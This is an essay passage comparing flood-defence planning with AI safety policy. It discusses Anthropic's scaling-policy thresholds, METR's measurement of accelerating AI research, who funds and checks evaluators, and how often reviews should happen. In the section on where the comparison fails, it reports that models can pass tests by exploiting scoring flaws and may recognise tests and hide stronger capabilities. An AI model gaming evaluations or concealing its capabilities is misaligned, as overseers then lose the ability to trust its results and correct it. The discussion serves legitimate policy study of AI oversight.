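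Anthropic had earlier weakened a commitment before any model tested it. In its original policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of criticisms. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list with a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

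A company stands to lose much more by pausing alone than by limiting access to part of a model. It can limit access quickly, keep selling the rest, and adjust the limits later. If it pauses alone, it may lose its position to rivals, and nobody compensates it. Limiting access resembles adding sand to a Dutch beach, while pausing is more like removing a house at Byron Bay. Based on the flood evidence, we should expect commitments to limit access to survive more often than commitments to pause.

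Yet both companies did slow down that autumn. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He also called for laws to stop companies from training or deploying models that cross set capability thresholds without matching safety improvements.

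These delays weaken the argument that companies will act only if a trigger binds them. But each company was free to choose when to stop and resume, which it would not be under a published rule.

### Has Anthropic reached its research threshold?

Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold of two years' progress in one year. It let four METR researchers examine its internal data for eleven weeks. They reported on 5 November that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

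*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded that the threshold already looked crossed. She and Anthropic could both be right, because Anthropic wrote in August and METR's estimate was for October. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 to 1.7 within weeks. METR's estimate was higher partly because it included models Anthropic had not released, so anyone relying on public models would have seen a slower rise.

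The answer also depends on whether the definition counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, with wide uncertainty, and counting only that part gives a speed-up of about 1.7 instead of 1.9. The count of Thames Barrier closures similarly combines closures for high tides with closures for river floods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated AI research threshold among the changes since the previous report, so anyone fairly assessing whether the threshold has been met has to specify which wording they are using.

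More data may narrow the interval, but a rule could settle now how to treat it. Anthropic would already have to act if safeguards became compulsory as soon as the interval included a doubling of speed, but not if the whole interval had to lie above a doubling. The first rule would produce more false alarms, and the second would lead to later action. Dutch planners faced the same choice when they graded their signals as weak, moderate or strong. It is better to choose before a company's results would trigger one rule but not the other.

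The *Financial Times* reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on the Swedish news site Techkoll. It is unclear which part, so this is weak evidence that the research threshold led to action.

### Who measures, who has to act and who pays?

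METR had about 30 staff when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* profiled it. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the large developers give it free computing credits. It warns that its limited capacity may force it to skip some models. AI monitoring therefore has the weakness that Hermans and colleagues described in water management, where only a few pay for monitoring that benefits everyone.

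METR also needs the developers' permission. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this with bank examiners, who are more strictly independent. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but that is the company's decision. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic could also censor the November report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to trust its judgement more than they should.

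The duty to act is clearer for AI than on the Thames, where the Environment Agency depends on hundreds of wall owners. A developer controls its own model and can restrict it the same day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release, with an internal advisory group and a board committee to review and oversee decisions. On the Dutch coast, having a single responsible agency, Rijkswaterstaat, helped turn surveys into works. But a developer's income depends on the capabilities it is supposed to restrict, a conflict of interest that Rijkswaterstaat does not have.

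The Dutch dike rules offer a better model for the division of work, because a water board gets no money for improvements until the state inspectorate has approved its assessment. An AI regulator could likewise require an independent check of the developer's assessment before allowing a model to be deployed. Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a regulator with the power to block a model. They would still need to specify who pays the testers, preferably without letting each developer choose its own.

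Developers bear the cost of precautions first. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. Rules that apply to all developers would spread that burden across competitors, but could also favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford it.

### How often would AI policy need a review?

A scheduled review has a clear advantage when people dispute whether an indicator has reached its trigger, because the review can begin without proof that it has. The Thames dates moved at a scheduled review even though Barrier closures showed no clear trend. A scheduled review of Anthropic's threshold would have to reach a dated decision on the available evidence, instead of leaving the question to rival commentators.

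Reassessments would have to be much more frequent than on any coast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Over the six years between Dutch reassessments, it would double 18 times if the trend lasted that long. Bengio and colleagues found an annual safety report too infrequent and published an update nine months after their first edition.

A review every three or four months would limit the change between reviews to about one doubling. But METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a review of that depth every quarter would be almost continuous. Evaluators who work permanently inside the company make more sense than a new team each time. (An ordinary time-horizon test takes METR at least one to two weeks.)

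A new model is often a better trigger for a review than a fixed date. OpenAI already requires a safety review at each stage, and Anthropic intends to wait 14 days before it uses a more capable new model for research on future AI capabilities. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. It is probably best to review each more capable new model, and to add a quarterly review in case a developer improves an existing model or keeps a new one to itself. Reviewers should also have a default for cases they can't resolve, such as keeping the stricter safeguards until the next review.

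### Where does the comparison fail?

AI developers respond to tests, whereas the sea is unaffected by a tide gauge. Companies have competed to beat one another's time-horizon scores, and a model can sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which METR's staff have to check for by hand. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden capabilities. The closest parallel among the flood and coastal cases is Byron Bay, where owners could pile up rocks to stop the erosion edge from moving but could not make it appear to be somewhere else.

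Financial incentives also differ. A flood agency may save money by delaying a wall, but it does not earn more as the sea rises. AI developers earn money from more capable models, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR examined it. A developer therefore has reasons to set its threshold high, interpret uncertain evidence in its own favour and revise a rule that has become expensive. This doesn't show that any company has done so dishonestly, but it makes independent measurement more important for AI than for coastal management.

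The difference in pace is the biggest practical problem. Planners on the Thames could take five years to turn new projections into new deadlines without much harm. In AI, a five-month delay would span more than one doubling. Gradual trends are also poor predictors of sudden changes, and a new training method could suddenly improve a dangerous capability in a single model.

AI policy has one advantage over coastal management, because a developer can stop training while its staff finish a safeguard. Engineers building a barrier have no such control over the sea. A waiting period would therefore create lead time, and if every leading developer observed it, a late trigger would do less damage than it does on a coast.

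### Do these differences leave anything to transfer?

A sceptic could reasonably argue that flood management offers very little guidance for AI policy. Flood planners know fairly well what happens when water reaches the top of a wall, but nobody can say with similar confidence which AI test score makes a disaster likely. AI time horizons also vary greatly by type of work. METR (2026) found they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for its software tasks.

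Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a trigger based on METR's time horizon would bring costly precautions too early. A sceptic can add that the flood record offers limited evidence. Its only numerical trigger with a long history of leading to works concerns sand on beaches, which can be replaced quickly and repeatedly.

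These objections are strong reasons not to copy the statistical methods or a century-long map of measures. They apply less to the lessons about institutions, because the pace of change did not cause those failures. The Signal Group had data but did not regularly compare it with the plan's assumptions. Hawke's Bay could not agree on who would pay, and Byron Bay had a clear numerical trigger but no workable way to enforce it. AI policy already has versions of all three problems, though the same remedies may not work.

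Astra is the best evidence for a different view, that a developer will enforce its own threshold without a regulator or a shared fund. Limiting access to one set of abilities is a fairly easy test of that view. A threshold that required a company to stop training its most valuable model while its competitors carried on would be a harder test.
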